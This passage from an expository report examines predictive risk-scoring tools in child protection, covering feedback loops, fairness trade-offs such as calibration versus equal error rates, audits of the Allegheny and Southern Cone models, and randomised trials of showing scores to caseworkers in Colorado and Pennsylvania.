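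| Year | Investigations, A and B | Harmed children found, A and B | Risk the model learns, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 and 300 | 30 and 15 | 3.0% and 1.5% |
| 1 | 700 and 200 | 35 and 10 | 3.5% and 1.0% |
| 2 | 800 and 100 | 40 and 5 | 4.0% and 0.5% |
| 3 | 900 and 0 | 45 and 0 | 4.5% and 0% |

The agency finds 45 harmed children every year, so the problem doesn't show in its overall results. By the third year it is missing 5 harmed children in A and all 50 in B.

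*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyses both rules under the names weighted and hierarchical prioritisation, and counts child welfare among the fields that often use the hierarchical kind. Allegheny's default for the highest scores resembles hierarchical prioritisation, but caseworkers still decide most other referrals themselves, so a low-scored group would not disappear from the county's records as B does here.

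The model in this example goes wrong because it counts every child nobody investigated as unharmed. If the agency divided its findings by the number of investigations, it would get 5 percent in both groups (30 out of 600 and 15 out of 300). The AFST avoids the simplest form of this mistake because its developers trained it only on screened-in children. But dividing by investigations gives the right answer here only because the agency picks children at random. Real caseworkers investigate the most worrying families first. If they investigate a larger share of A, they include less worrying families there, and the rates for investigated children in the two groups are no longer comparable.

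### What theory says about such loops

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) prove related results for police patrols. They model a city with two areas as an urn with balls of two colours. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the area of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

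When both areas have the same crime rate, the first area's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With 30 and 15 balls, like the findings in A and B, that share would average two thirds and usually settle within about seven percentage points of that. When the rates differ even slightly, such as 10 and 11 percent, all the patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate.

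Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the data regardless of where police patrol. In a simulation using drug-use estimates for two areas of Oakland, California, the correct share of patrols for the busier area was 56.7 percent. When the data included only crimes discovered by police, that area ended up with every patrol. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 60 percent if discoveries and residents' reports are weighted equally.

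Child protection data include both reports, such as a teacher's call, and discoveries, such as a second problem that an investigator notices during a home visit. Since cases start with calls, a runaway loop seems less likely than in the patrol model. But the reassuring result assumes that reports match the true rate of problems everywhere, and families who see more teachers, nurses and police officers probably draw more calls.

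Ensign and colleagues propose keeping fewer of the discoveries from places the police visit often. Equivalently, the agency can divide each group's findings by its chance of receiving a visit. In the worked example, that gives 30 / 0.6 = 50 and 15 / 0.3 = 50, the true numbers. This remedy also requires overlap. It fails once B gets no investigations, because the agency would be dividing zero by zero.

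The urn is a special case of performative prediction, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026). In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use this term for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The researchers call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it, so that retraining on those data gives the same model. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model when small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, there may be no single stable model, or it may be too hard to compute, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

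A model can be stable and still be inaccurate. The model that gave A 3 percent and B 1.5 percent was perfectly stable and matched the agency's findings every year, but it was wrong about the children.

Minimising error doesn't guarantee a good result either. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin would land heads 70 percent of the time without a prediction, and a prediction above 50 percent raises that chance by a tenth of the difference. A prediction of 72.2 percent is stable, because the coin then lands heads 72.2 percent of the time. A prediction of 75 percent has a smaller average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5 percent of the time, because the higher prediction makes the coin less random. Similarly, a risk model could improve its accuracy by making families' futures more predictable without benefiting the families.

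### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

An agency that hopes to catch such problems by checking whether its tool treats groups equally first has to decide which quantity should be equal.

The best-known dispute about this concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51 percent for Black defendants in the data and 39 percent for white defendants.

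Suppose a tool screens two groups of 1,000 children and flags some for investigation. In each group, 40 percent of the flagged children later enter care, and the tool catches 60 percent of all the children who do so.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Children who later enter care | 100 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged children who do not enter care | 90 | 45 |
| Chance of placement, given a flag | 60/150 = 40% | 30/75 = 40% |
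| False positive rate | 90/900 = 10% | 45/950 = 4.7% |

A child in C who will never enter care is about twice as likely to get a flag as such a child in D. To equalise the false positive rates at 10 percent, the agency would have to flag 50 more children in D who will not enter care. A flag there would then mean a 24 percent chance of placement, against 40 percent in C. Chouldechova gives the general relation:

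FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate (here, the share of the group who enter care), and PPV is the chance that a flagged child is placed in care. If the two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their FPRs must differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. Let a be the average score of the children who later enter care and b the average score of those who do not. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

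p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, so b = (1 − a) × p / (1 − p)

If two groups have the same a and the same b but different base rates p, both equations can hold only if a is 1 and b is 0, which means perfect prediction. The result applies equally to a caseworker who estimates risk without a computer.

The theorem doesn't determine which kind of equality an agency should give up, or establish that a difference in recorded base rates reflects a difference in harm. In the feedback example, the true rate was 5 percent in both groups and only the findings differed, so a model could pass a calibration check against those findings and still estimate harm to the children incorrectly.

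False positive rates have a related weakness. Coston and colleagues describe a school where a tutor gets every student who attends through an exam, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without help has a higher false positive rate for boys, because the boys it flagged got help and passed. Some of the false positives at Douglas County's highest score may likewise be cases where an investigation led to help that kept the family together.

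### Looking for a loop in a real agency

A feedback loop is complete only if scores change decisions, those decisions change the records, and the new records change later scores. To trace the loop, an agency would need to keep the score, the model version and the decision for every referral, including those it screened out. It would also need an outcome that is recorded whether or not anyone investigates, such as injuries treated in hospital.

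It could then fit the same model twice, on records from before and after the tool was introduced, and compare the scores the two versions give the same families. If the newer version gave higher scores to the kinds of families the tool had picked out for investigation, but their children's injury rates had not risen, that would be good evidence of a loop. Changes in policy or in who calls the hotline could produce a similar pattern, though.

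To separate the tool's effect from such changes, researchers need decisions to differ for reasons unrelated to the family. Investigating some low-scoring families at random would achieve this, but the agency would struggle to justify the visit to a mother chosen by chance. Showing caseworkers the score on only some referrals is easier to defend. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found a county where this had happened by accident because its computer system could display the score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones.

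Nobody appears to have published a measurement of a complete loop in child protection. There is good evidence for the first link, from scores to decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that giving supervisors access to scores increased placements of the highest-risk children in the Northampton County trial. Scores don't always have much effect, though. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout did little or nothing for students' success.

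The training data for the first two versions of Allegheny County's AFST predates the tool's use, so it cannot reflect the tool's effects. The developers trained the first version on referrals from April 2010 to July 2014, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They used the same period for the second and followed the children only until 31 July 2016, just before the tool went live. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) adds that investigators never see the score, so a high score cannot directly influence their findings.

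A model's scores can also affect its later inputs, without any retraining. If a high score leads to an investigation, the investigation goes into the family's file, and the family may score higher at the next call because of it. This feedback loop need not widen racial gaps, and Rittenhouse (2026) finds that the gaps between Black and white children in screening and removal narrowed after the county adopted the tool. To detect the loop, researchers would have to compare families with similar histories, some of whom were investigated only because of their score, and see how the model scores them at the next call.

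## Audits of the records and the models

The usual way to check a predictive risk model is to run it on old cases and compare its scores with what happened to the children. Researchers have done this for several models, some working with the agency and others as its critics. They have also checked the records, because a model is trained on what staff entered years earlier.

### How often a high score is right

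Suppose an agency scores 1,000 children, and 100 of them later enter foster care. Its model flags 75 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 25 percent of the other 900, for a total of 75 + 225 = 300 children. The model classifies three in four of all the children correctly, but only one in four of those it flags enters care. It also misses 25 children who do enter care.

The share of flags that are wrong rises as the outcome becomes rarer. If only 3 of the 1,000 children entered care, the same two rates would produce about 2 correct flags and 249 wrong ones.

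The figures for Allegheny County's tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), are close to those in the first example. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) started with 76,964 county records, one for each child on each referral between April 2010 and July 2014. They kept the 46,503 records of children whom the county had screened in, fitted models on 32,086 and tested them on the other 14,417. When set to flag the top quarter of scores, a copy of the original AFST flagged 54 percent of the children who entered care within two years and 20 percent of those who did not. About 13 percent of screened-in children entered care, so roughly 29 percent of the flags would have been correct.

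The team, which included two of the tool's developers, tested a copy because the tests of the original were flawed. The developers had split the records at random, so one sibling could be in the training data and another in the test data. Siblings on the same referral tend to have the same outcome, which made the test too easy. The developers had also chosen the model's 71 predictors using all the records, including those meant for testing. Both mistakes made the tool look better than it was, though apparently not by much. Allegheny County's original report gave an AUC of about 76 percent, and the copy's was 74 percent. By the time the correction appeared, the county had been using the tool for about a year and a half.

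Some other methods did better on the same test. XGBoost reached an AUC of 80 percent and identified 61 percent of the children who entered care. A plain logistic regression with all roughly 800 available variables had the lowest AUC, 70 percent, presumably because it fitted chance patterns in the data.

Whether a tool is useful when seven in ten of its flags are wrong depends partly on the alternatives. One is a simple rule that flags any referral naming someone who has had at least two other referrals in the past year. In the county's report, this rule flagged 21 percent of the records, and 15 percent of the flagged children later entered care. When the model flagged the same number of records, 27 percent of the flagged children later entered care. The developers made this comparison before they found their testing mistakes, but those mistakes seem too small to explain the difference.

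The report also identified 21 children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral. Caseworkers had screened out 10 of those referrals. The developers could calculate scores for 18 of the 21 children, and half of those scores were 15 or higher. The other half were well below 18, the score at which the county's default applies. By design, about 30 percent of all scores are 15 or higher, so the model did somewhat better than chance, but 18 cases are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

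A much larger system shows how misleading a high AUC can be. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit that their organisation, Eticas, carried out in 2019 and 2020 for a government in South America's Southern Cone. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The findings came out only in July 2026, without the country's name.

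The model scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven official sources, including school and criminal records. Each month it produces priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas and suggests an alert for children in the top 5 percent. The model predicts an administrative intervention, entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family, although officials described its output as a child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers chose this outcome from five candidates because the model could predict it best.

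About 3 in 1,000 children enter the programme. The model's AUC was 94 percent, but at the alert threshold it flagged only 73 percent of the children who were later separated. The table compares this with the earlier figures per 10,000 children scored, assuming exactly 5 percent of children in the Southern Cone system receive an alert.

| | Invented example | Copy of the AFST | Southern Cone model |
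|---|---|---|---|
| Children who enter care or the programme | 1,000 | about 1,300 | about 30 |
| Children flagged | 3,000 | about 2,440 | 500 |
| Flagged children who enter | 750 | about 700 | about 22 |
| Children missed | 250 | about 600 | about 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 29% | about 4% |

The Southern Cone model has a much higher AUC than the AFST, but its flags are much less likely to be correct. The AFST ranks only children whom someone has already reported. The Southern Cone model ranks children across a whole country, and most of them are easy to rule out, which raises the AUC. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry most about the children it misses. A caseworker who hears that the model is "94 percent accurate" may dismiss the case of a child without an alert, although more than a quarter of the children later separated had none.

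An alert still means that a child is about 15 times as likely as average to be separated. Alerts could be a sensible way to decide which families to offer help first, but they would be a bad reason to suspect a parent.

In 2020 the research body What Works for Children's Social Care reported on models it had built with four local authorities in England to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child's case would escalate to a formal protection plan. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that the models missed four in five of the children at risk on average, and that six in ten of their flags were wrong. Adding text from social workers' reports improved some models and made others worse. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the result for text may no longer hold.

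The researchers had decided in advance to count a model as successful if its average precision was above 65 percent. Average precision measures how often flags are right, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the children at risk. According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), none of the 24 models passed, although ten had AUCs above 65 percent. The threshold was demanding, although What Works called it a low benchmark. The outcomes affected only 2 to 17 percent of children, and random guessing would give an average precision of about the same size. The original AFST would have failed too, since no more than about half of the children with its highest score entered care. So the English and American models may differ less in quality than the verdicts on them suggest.

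### Differences between groups

Chouldechova and colleagues also found that, at the top of the scale, Black and white children with the same score entered care at different rates. Among screened-in children who scored 20 on the copy of the AFST, 50 percent of Black children entered care, compared with 30 percent of white children. A white child with a score of 20 was about as likely to enter care as a Black child with a score of 18. The researchers found no strong sign of a similar problem when they compared children by poverty or sex.

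On the usual reading, the tool overestimated the risk for white children relative to Black children, and the team considered recalibrating the scores within each group. This would have raised the highest-scoring Black children's scores relative to white children's. If agencies and courts remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, recalibration would also have built that difference into the tool. We can't tell from the audit whether they do, because its only measure of danger is placement.

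The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, obtained almost the same records from the county, along with the model's weights. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) is openly critical of child welfare agencies, but its figures come from the county's own data. The county did not comment on the findings before publication, although the ACLU asked it to twice.

One finding is that the tool uses the highest score among the children as the result for the whole household. For example, if a call was about a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings, aged 10 and 15, scored 10 and 18, the caseworker would see a high-risk label because of the 15-year-old's score.

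Under this rule, 33 percent of Black households in the data would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20 percent of other households. Like the county, the audit counted a household as Black if the records listed at least one person on the referral as Black. Black households also had higher scores than other households of the same size, so family size does not explain the gap. When the ACLU looked at each child's score separately, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score except 1 and 20. The choice of what to show caseworkers therefore widened the gap without changing the model's predictions. The county requires caseworkers to consider every child on a referral, but they could do that just as well with a separate score for each child.

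Developers sometimes try to prevent such differences by leaving race or ethnicity out of the model, as the designers of the Southern Cone system did with indigenous status. The model still gave indigenous children high-risk predictions about 28 percent more often than other children, because other variables carried some of the same information. Leaving the variable out mainly made the difference harder to monitor.

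The same model predicted high risk for citizens 1.62 times as often as for foreign children. Missing data may explain some of the gap, since many migrant children lack a national identification number and probably have fewer records. The system is supposed to find children who need support, so a child in danger who gets a low score could go without it. At an American hotline, a low score might instead spare a family an investigation.

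These ratios compare how often the model predicts high risk in each group, but a difference between groups does not by itself mean the predictions are wrong. For example, predicted risk rose steeply with age, which would be accurate if teenagers enter the programme more often.

### What goes into the records

The county wanted decisions to draw on as much information as possible. The ACLU tested what some of this information added by removing it and retraining the model. Without juvenile probation records, the AUC fell from 73.9 to 73.7 percent, so the model put about two more pairs in every thousand in the wrong order. Removing every variable that records whether someone had *ever* been in a particular system, such as the county jail, had the same small effect.

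These records are more common in Black households. Twenty-seven percent of Black households included someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9 percent of other households. For county jail records, the figures were 65 and 40 percent. A parent who spent a night in jail fifteen years ago can do nothing to remove that entry, so the entry fails Jorgensen's control condition.

Removing the "ever" variables would have narrowed the racial gap only slightly. Among referrals that named five or more people, the high-risk rule recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without those variables, the gap was 15.6 points. The other records apparently contain much of the same information, which would also explain why accuracy barely changed. The best argument for dropping the variables is therefore that they burden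 people for a past they cannot change while adding almost no accuracy.

Records of mental health and addiction treatment raise a similar problem. The ACLU found pairs of people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used the county's behavioural health services. The score was up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had used them, enough to move a household from 15 to the high-risk threshold of 18. Some of the conditions involved count as disabilities under American law, which is why the US Justice Department has taken an interest. The records come from public services, so private therapy would probably not appear in them. A poorer parent who gets help may therefore receive a higher score than a richer parent with the same illness. Removing these records also left the AUC almost unchanged.

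In the Southern Cone system, 40 variables described mothers and only 15 described fathers. Having information about the mother on file roughly doubled the chance of a high-risk prediction, while having information about the father was associated with a lower chance. A child with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency was almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction. That may partly reflect real danger, but it also means that one contact with the agency, justified or not, can raise the scores of a whole family.

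The audit also found technical faults. The model gave large weights to some circumstances that almost never appeared in its training data, such as a mother's drug or alcohol abuse, which was recorded for 0.3 percent of children. The developers excluded children aged 16 and 17, and those without information about their parents, from both training and testing, but the system still scored them every month. Eticas recommended changes but does not know whether the government made any of them.

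All of these audits take the entries in the records as given. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) examines how well such entries match what caseworkers wrote in their own words. It uses 2,000 cases from Washington State in which caseworkers filled in the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a checklist that more than 30 states have adopted. During an investigation, the caseworker rates each risk factor from 0 to 5. Earlier researchers had separately turned the caseworkers' written notes on the same cases into numbers.

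The notes and the form often differed. The form recorded no risk on the relevant point in 31.5 percent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, 27 percent where they described economic hardship, and 23 percent where they described a lack of basic resources. Conversely, the form rated the risk from a child's inability to protect themselves as moderate or higher in 45 percent of cases where the notes indicated no such risk.

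These percentages do not measure how often WARM is wrong, because the same caseworker usually wrote both accounts and either could be incomplete. A caseworker might rate sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, but write in the notes that the child is now safe because the mother has acted to protect her. A model trained only on the form would have data on the abuse but not on the mother's response.

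The researchers also fitted a logistic regression that predicted the overall risk level from the separate ratings. The parent's cooperation with the agency had the largest weight, 0.42, so each extra point for poor cooperation multiplied the odds of a higher-risk result by e^0.42, or about 1.5. Caseworkers who rated a parent as uncooperative also tended to give poor ratings for parenting skills and nurturance. A parent who refuses to let a caseworker in may be hiding something, but may also be frightened or following a lawyer's advice. The form records only a single number, whatever the reason, and the caseworker may be choosing it after an unpleasant visit.

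The AFST does not use WARM. But its developers did draw on findings from earlier investigations, and those probably depend on similar impressions.

### Comparing the model with a caseworker

Defenders of these tools often say that caseworkers alone would do worse. Allegheny's records seem to offer a way to check. In data from 2010 to 2014, 13 percent of children screened in for investigation entered care within two years, compared with 5 percent of those screened out. Caseworkers screened in about half of all children, so roughly seven in ten of those who later entered care came from that half. Random selection would have put the figure at about five in ten.

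This could mean that caseworkers are fairly good at spotting danger. It could also mean that an investigation makes placement more likely, because the investigator finds problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The records can't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't provide a fair score for human judgement to compare with the model's. They also provide little evidence about how the model performs on screened-out children.

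Chouldechova and colleagues point to decades of research in which statistical models usually predicted better than human experts. That is a good reason to take the models seriously, but a caseworker at the hotline has information the model lacks. The first AFST did not consider the allegation, so a family with a clean record could receive a low score even while the caller was describing a child in immediate danger. The relevant comparison is between a caseworker with the score and the same caseworker without it, but cases from before the tool was introduced include only decisions made without the score.

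An audit of old cases also cannot show what caseworkers will do once they have a score. If two counties used the same model on similar families, but staff followed its scores in only one, the audit results for accuracy and fairness would be the same in both. Staff do sometimes ignore such advice: Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in employment services that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for recommending programmes to jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

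## Randomised trials with caseworkers

An agency can test what a risk score adds by showing it to caseworkers for some families and hiding it for others. If the families are chosen at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, including in what caseworkers hear on the phone but don't write down. Researchers have run at least three such trials in American child protection agencies, two in Colorado and one in Pennsylvania. In each, the score predicted placement and staff were free to ignore it.

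### Deciding at random who gets a score

The earliest trial ran for a year from February 2019 in Douglas County, Colorado, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The county randomly assigned review teams either to see the score or to work without it. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman then compared the teams' decisions. They also set out to study later referrals, placements and the time each decision took, according to their abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024).

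Eiermann and colleagues, who studied transcripts of some of the meetings, call the trial's effects unexpectedly modest. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites an estimate that the tool cut the time taken to process each referral by about 5 percent, which would be half a minute in a ten-minute discussion.

Scores could matter more than these results suggest, because the design made differences hard to detect. A family referred to the hotline twice might be assessed first by a team with the score and then by a team without it, which makes the children's later outcomes harder to compare. The same team's habits also affected every decision made at a meeting, so there were fewer independent comparisons than children.

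Placement in care is hard to study in any trial because it is rare. If 2.2 percent of children would enter care during a trial, as in Colorado's second one, researchers would need nearly 10,000 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction.

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes that second trial, which Allegheny County's summary places in Larimer County. The researchers randomly assigned households, instead of teams, to have their scores shown to staff or hidden. A family received its status when it was first referred and kept it at every later call. Because many children had relatives in several households, the researchers assigned the mothers and gave each child the mother's status. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals.

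Each weekday morning, teams of about six, from a pool of roughly 170 staff, discussed the new referrals. After someone read out the caller's account, a team member looked the family up in the tool, which showed either the children's scores or nothing. Staff wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one. The investigators who later visited homes had no access to the tool. The model did not use the current allegation. A score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance of placement within two years.

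The staff knew about the trial, but many of the families can't have known, because families often never learn about a referral that the county screens out. The trial can therefore measure how staff access to a score changed what happened to families, but it provides no evidence on whether they would have agreed to the scoring.

### Fewer injuries in Larimer County

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from across the state, so their main result doesn't depend on what the agency chose to investigate. Doctors rarely record maltreatment as such. In the group without scores, there was about one visit with a maltreatment code for every 77 children. The researchers therefore combined several kinds of visit into a harm index. These include emergency and other high-priority visits, injuries, injuries from assault or self-harm, visits coded as maltreatment, and emergencies that ordinary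 care should have prevented, such as some asthma attacks. For each kind, they calculated how far a child was from the average of the group without scores:

z = (child's visits − average visits) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely children in that group vary. The index is the average of a child's z values, rescaled so that the group without scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It leaves out the first 30 days after the referral, when a child might see a doctor because of the investigation itself.

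In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose scores staff could see had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries. The p-value is 0.068, so if the score made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. Researchers usually look for a figure below 5 in 100.

The estimate has shrunk with each version. It was 32 percent in a 2024 conference abstract and 29 percent in the January 2025 version. Much of the latest drop is probably due to the choice of sample. The 29 percent figure covered only the 3,431 children referred in the trial's first year, a restriction Grimon and Mills had not planned.

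There was a sensible reason to exclude children referred late in the trial. Staff could see every family's score from the end of March 2022, and the hospital records stopped in June, so there was little time for a difference to appear among these children. The 2026 version counts all 4,681 children, which removes a choice made after the fact but may understate what the tool would do if it stayed in place longer.

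In the 2025 version, visits coded as maltreatment, the most direct measure of abuse, fell by 0.0014 per child, far too little to distinguish from chance. The clearest improvement was among a small number of children who were repeatedly in hospital. Access to the score prevented about two thirds of the cases in the worst 1 percent of the harm index, or roughly 20 children.

Grimon and Mills estimate that preventing the maltreatment of 20 children would save the public $1.25 million, compared with about $280,000 to build the tool and run it for two years. They assume that each of those children would otherwise have been maltreated, which hospital visits alone can't establish.

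Placebo tests showed no difference between the groups in visits for cancer and COVID, which makes it less likely that injury visits fell because worried parents avoided hospitals.

### How a score could help staff who didn't follow it

Staff with the score investigated about 30 percent of referrals, the same as staff without it, and they investigated no more of the high-scoring children. If the fall in injuries is real, they must have been better at choosing which children to investigate among those with similar scores.

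There is some evidence that staff who saw the scores chose better which children to investigate. Random assignment should have made the two groups of children equally at risk at the start. Among children the county screened out, those whose scores staff had seen later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than those whose scores staff had not seen. Neither set of children was investigated, so staff with the scores had presumably screened out safer children and kept more of those in danger for investigation. The county sometimes offers voluntary help to families it screens out, so better use of that help could explain part of the difference.

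Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 percent when it had not.

The 2024 abstract reported that staff with the tool investigated more low-scoring children and fewer high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills have since dropped this finding. They traced it to 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings where staff did not use the tool.

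The researchers attribute the gains to a change in what staff paid attention to. The score already sums up a family's history, so a team that has it can spend more effort on what it leaves out, such as the caller's new information. Teams with the score were 7 percent more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and 6.5 percent more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

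The researchers were interested in attention before they saw the results. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials in economics, lists the number of characters staff typed about a family's history as a planned outcome. The evidence is still thin, since words like "now" and "children" could turn up in almost any discussion. A model that used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had seen the score reached an AUC of only about 55 percent, barely better than guessing.

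If the explanation is right, the gains may depend on the tool using only past records. The county limited it in this way so that staff would still have to think about the allegation. The current Allegheny model also uses the type of allegation, so its users may not divide the work in the same way.

The score also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Without it, Larimer staff investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. Having the score led staff to investigate fewer Black children, particularly those with low scores. But Black children made up less than 4 percent of the sample, about 170 in all, so a ten-point change in their investigation rate in one trial group amounts to eight or nine children.

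Racial gaps in harm recorded by hospitals also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount. Allegheny County's summary still cites a 2022 draft's estimate that the gap in injury hospitalisations fell by 56 percent, but later versions of the draft don't support stating that figure so confidently.

### Letting the algorithm decide

The trial had no group to test whether the county would have done better by investigating the children with the highest scores, because state law requires investigations for some allegations and rules them out for others, whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimated the answer from the group whose caseworkers did not see the scores. They ranked those children by score, assumed the county would investigate the top 30 percent, and calculated the harm for four kinds of case.

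| What staff did | What the algorithm would do | Harm assumed if the algorithm decided |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigate | As recorded |
| Screened out | Screen out | As recorded |
| Investigated | Screen out | As recorded, as if losing the investigation did no damage |
| Screened out | Investigate | As recorded, minus an assumed benefit R |

The third row favours the algorithm, since some of those children probably needed the investigation. In the fourth row, R can reduce a child's harm only to the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits. The researchers tried a range of values for R because nobody knows how much an investigation helps.

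For values of R below one standard deviation, staff with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One standard deviation would be a very large benefit, about twice the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not. Following the algorithm alone would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without the score.

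A county could instead keep its caseworkers but require an investigation above some score, much as Allegheny's default does. Larimer's results suggest that this would mainly help staff who can't see the scores. Among screened-out children who scored 20, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff couldn't see the score and 0.1 above when they could. Staff who saw the score seem to have already picked out most of the children the rule would catch, although this comparison is also only borderline significant (p = 0.070).

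All of these estimates are for an algorithm that cannot use the caller's account. An algorithm that could use it might do better alone, and the trial can't rule that out.

### More placements in Northampton County

Jason Baron, Arkadev Ghosh and Richard Lombardo ran the third trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, saw the score alongside the usual records. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that access to the score led to more placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps had widened.

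In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models*, Baron stresses that a high score means only that the model predicts the child is very likely to be removed within two years. It is not an instruction to remove the child. But in the trial, revealing the score made removal more likely. This affects any check of the model's accuracy, as some invented figures show.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
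|---|---|---|
| Placements among 100 high-scoring children | 30 | 40 |
| Placements among 900 other children | 45 | 45 |
| Share of high scores followed by placement | 30% | 40% |
| Share of placed children who had high scores | 30/75 = 40% | 40/85 = 47% |

An auditor who saw only the right-hand column would think the model was more accurate on both measures, although the model and the children are the same. If developers then retrained the model on those records, the new version would give similar families an even higher probability of placement.

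Researchers can avoid this mistake during a trial by hiding some families' scores from supervisors and comparing those scores with the families' placements, which the scores did not influence. An agency could keep a small group of such families permanently and use it to test or train later versions of the tool. Larimer County lost its comparison group when it gave staff everyone's scores at the end of the trial.

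The extra placements in Northampton may have been justified. StateScoop presents the fall in later referrals as a sign that children were safer, and some of them probably were. But some referrals would disappear whether or not removal was good for the child, because a child in foster care can't come to school hungry from her mother's flat. Hospital records like those in the Larimer trial would be a better test, though they wouldn't show the distress of separation.

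Northampton's effects were concentrated among high-scoring children, but Larimer's staff took no more action on such children than before. This difference may be partly due to when staff saw the score. Larimer's teams saw it once, just after hearing the allegation and before anyone had visited the home. Northampton's supervisors could use it to have a particular family watched more closely, and Baron describes it as a nudge to do so. A caseworker who watches a family more closely will probably find more problems, including some that exist in other homes too. The two counties may also differ in how readily they remove children.

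Effects may change as a tool becomes routine. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found that access to scores led staff to screen in fewer low-risk referrals, though this effect weakened over time, and had no effect on higher-risk ones. They studied the county where only morning sessions could display the score, so families were not randomly assigned. Grimon and Mills found no similar weakening over their 17-month study.

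To observe a complete feedback loop, researchers would have to keep the two groups separate until developers had retrained the model on the results. They could at least use Larimer's design to test whether a tool changes its own inputs, because 42 percent of the children were reported to the hotline again during the trial and stayed in the same group. Any such effect would probably be small, since staff with the score didn't investigate more often than staff without it.

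### Showing scores to judges and lawyers

These trials gave scores to agency staff, but judges order most placements. In a survey experiment from 2024, attorneys, law students and judges with child welfare experience made decisions about placing and removing foster children. Seeing the results of a predictive risk model changed some of those decisions. People may answer a survey more casually than they would rule on a real family, so the size of the effect in court is uncertain.

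Even a small effect in court would matter, because a judge who relied on the score would be using a forecast of judges' decisions as evidence in making their own decision. That judge would also be counting the family's history twice if the agency had already presented it to the court.

A larger trial in real courtrooms might find that children do better on average when judges see the score, but that result would not give a judge a reason to remove a particular mother's child.

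## Before-and-after comparisons of deployed tools

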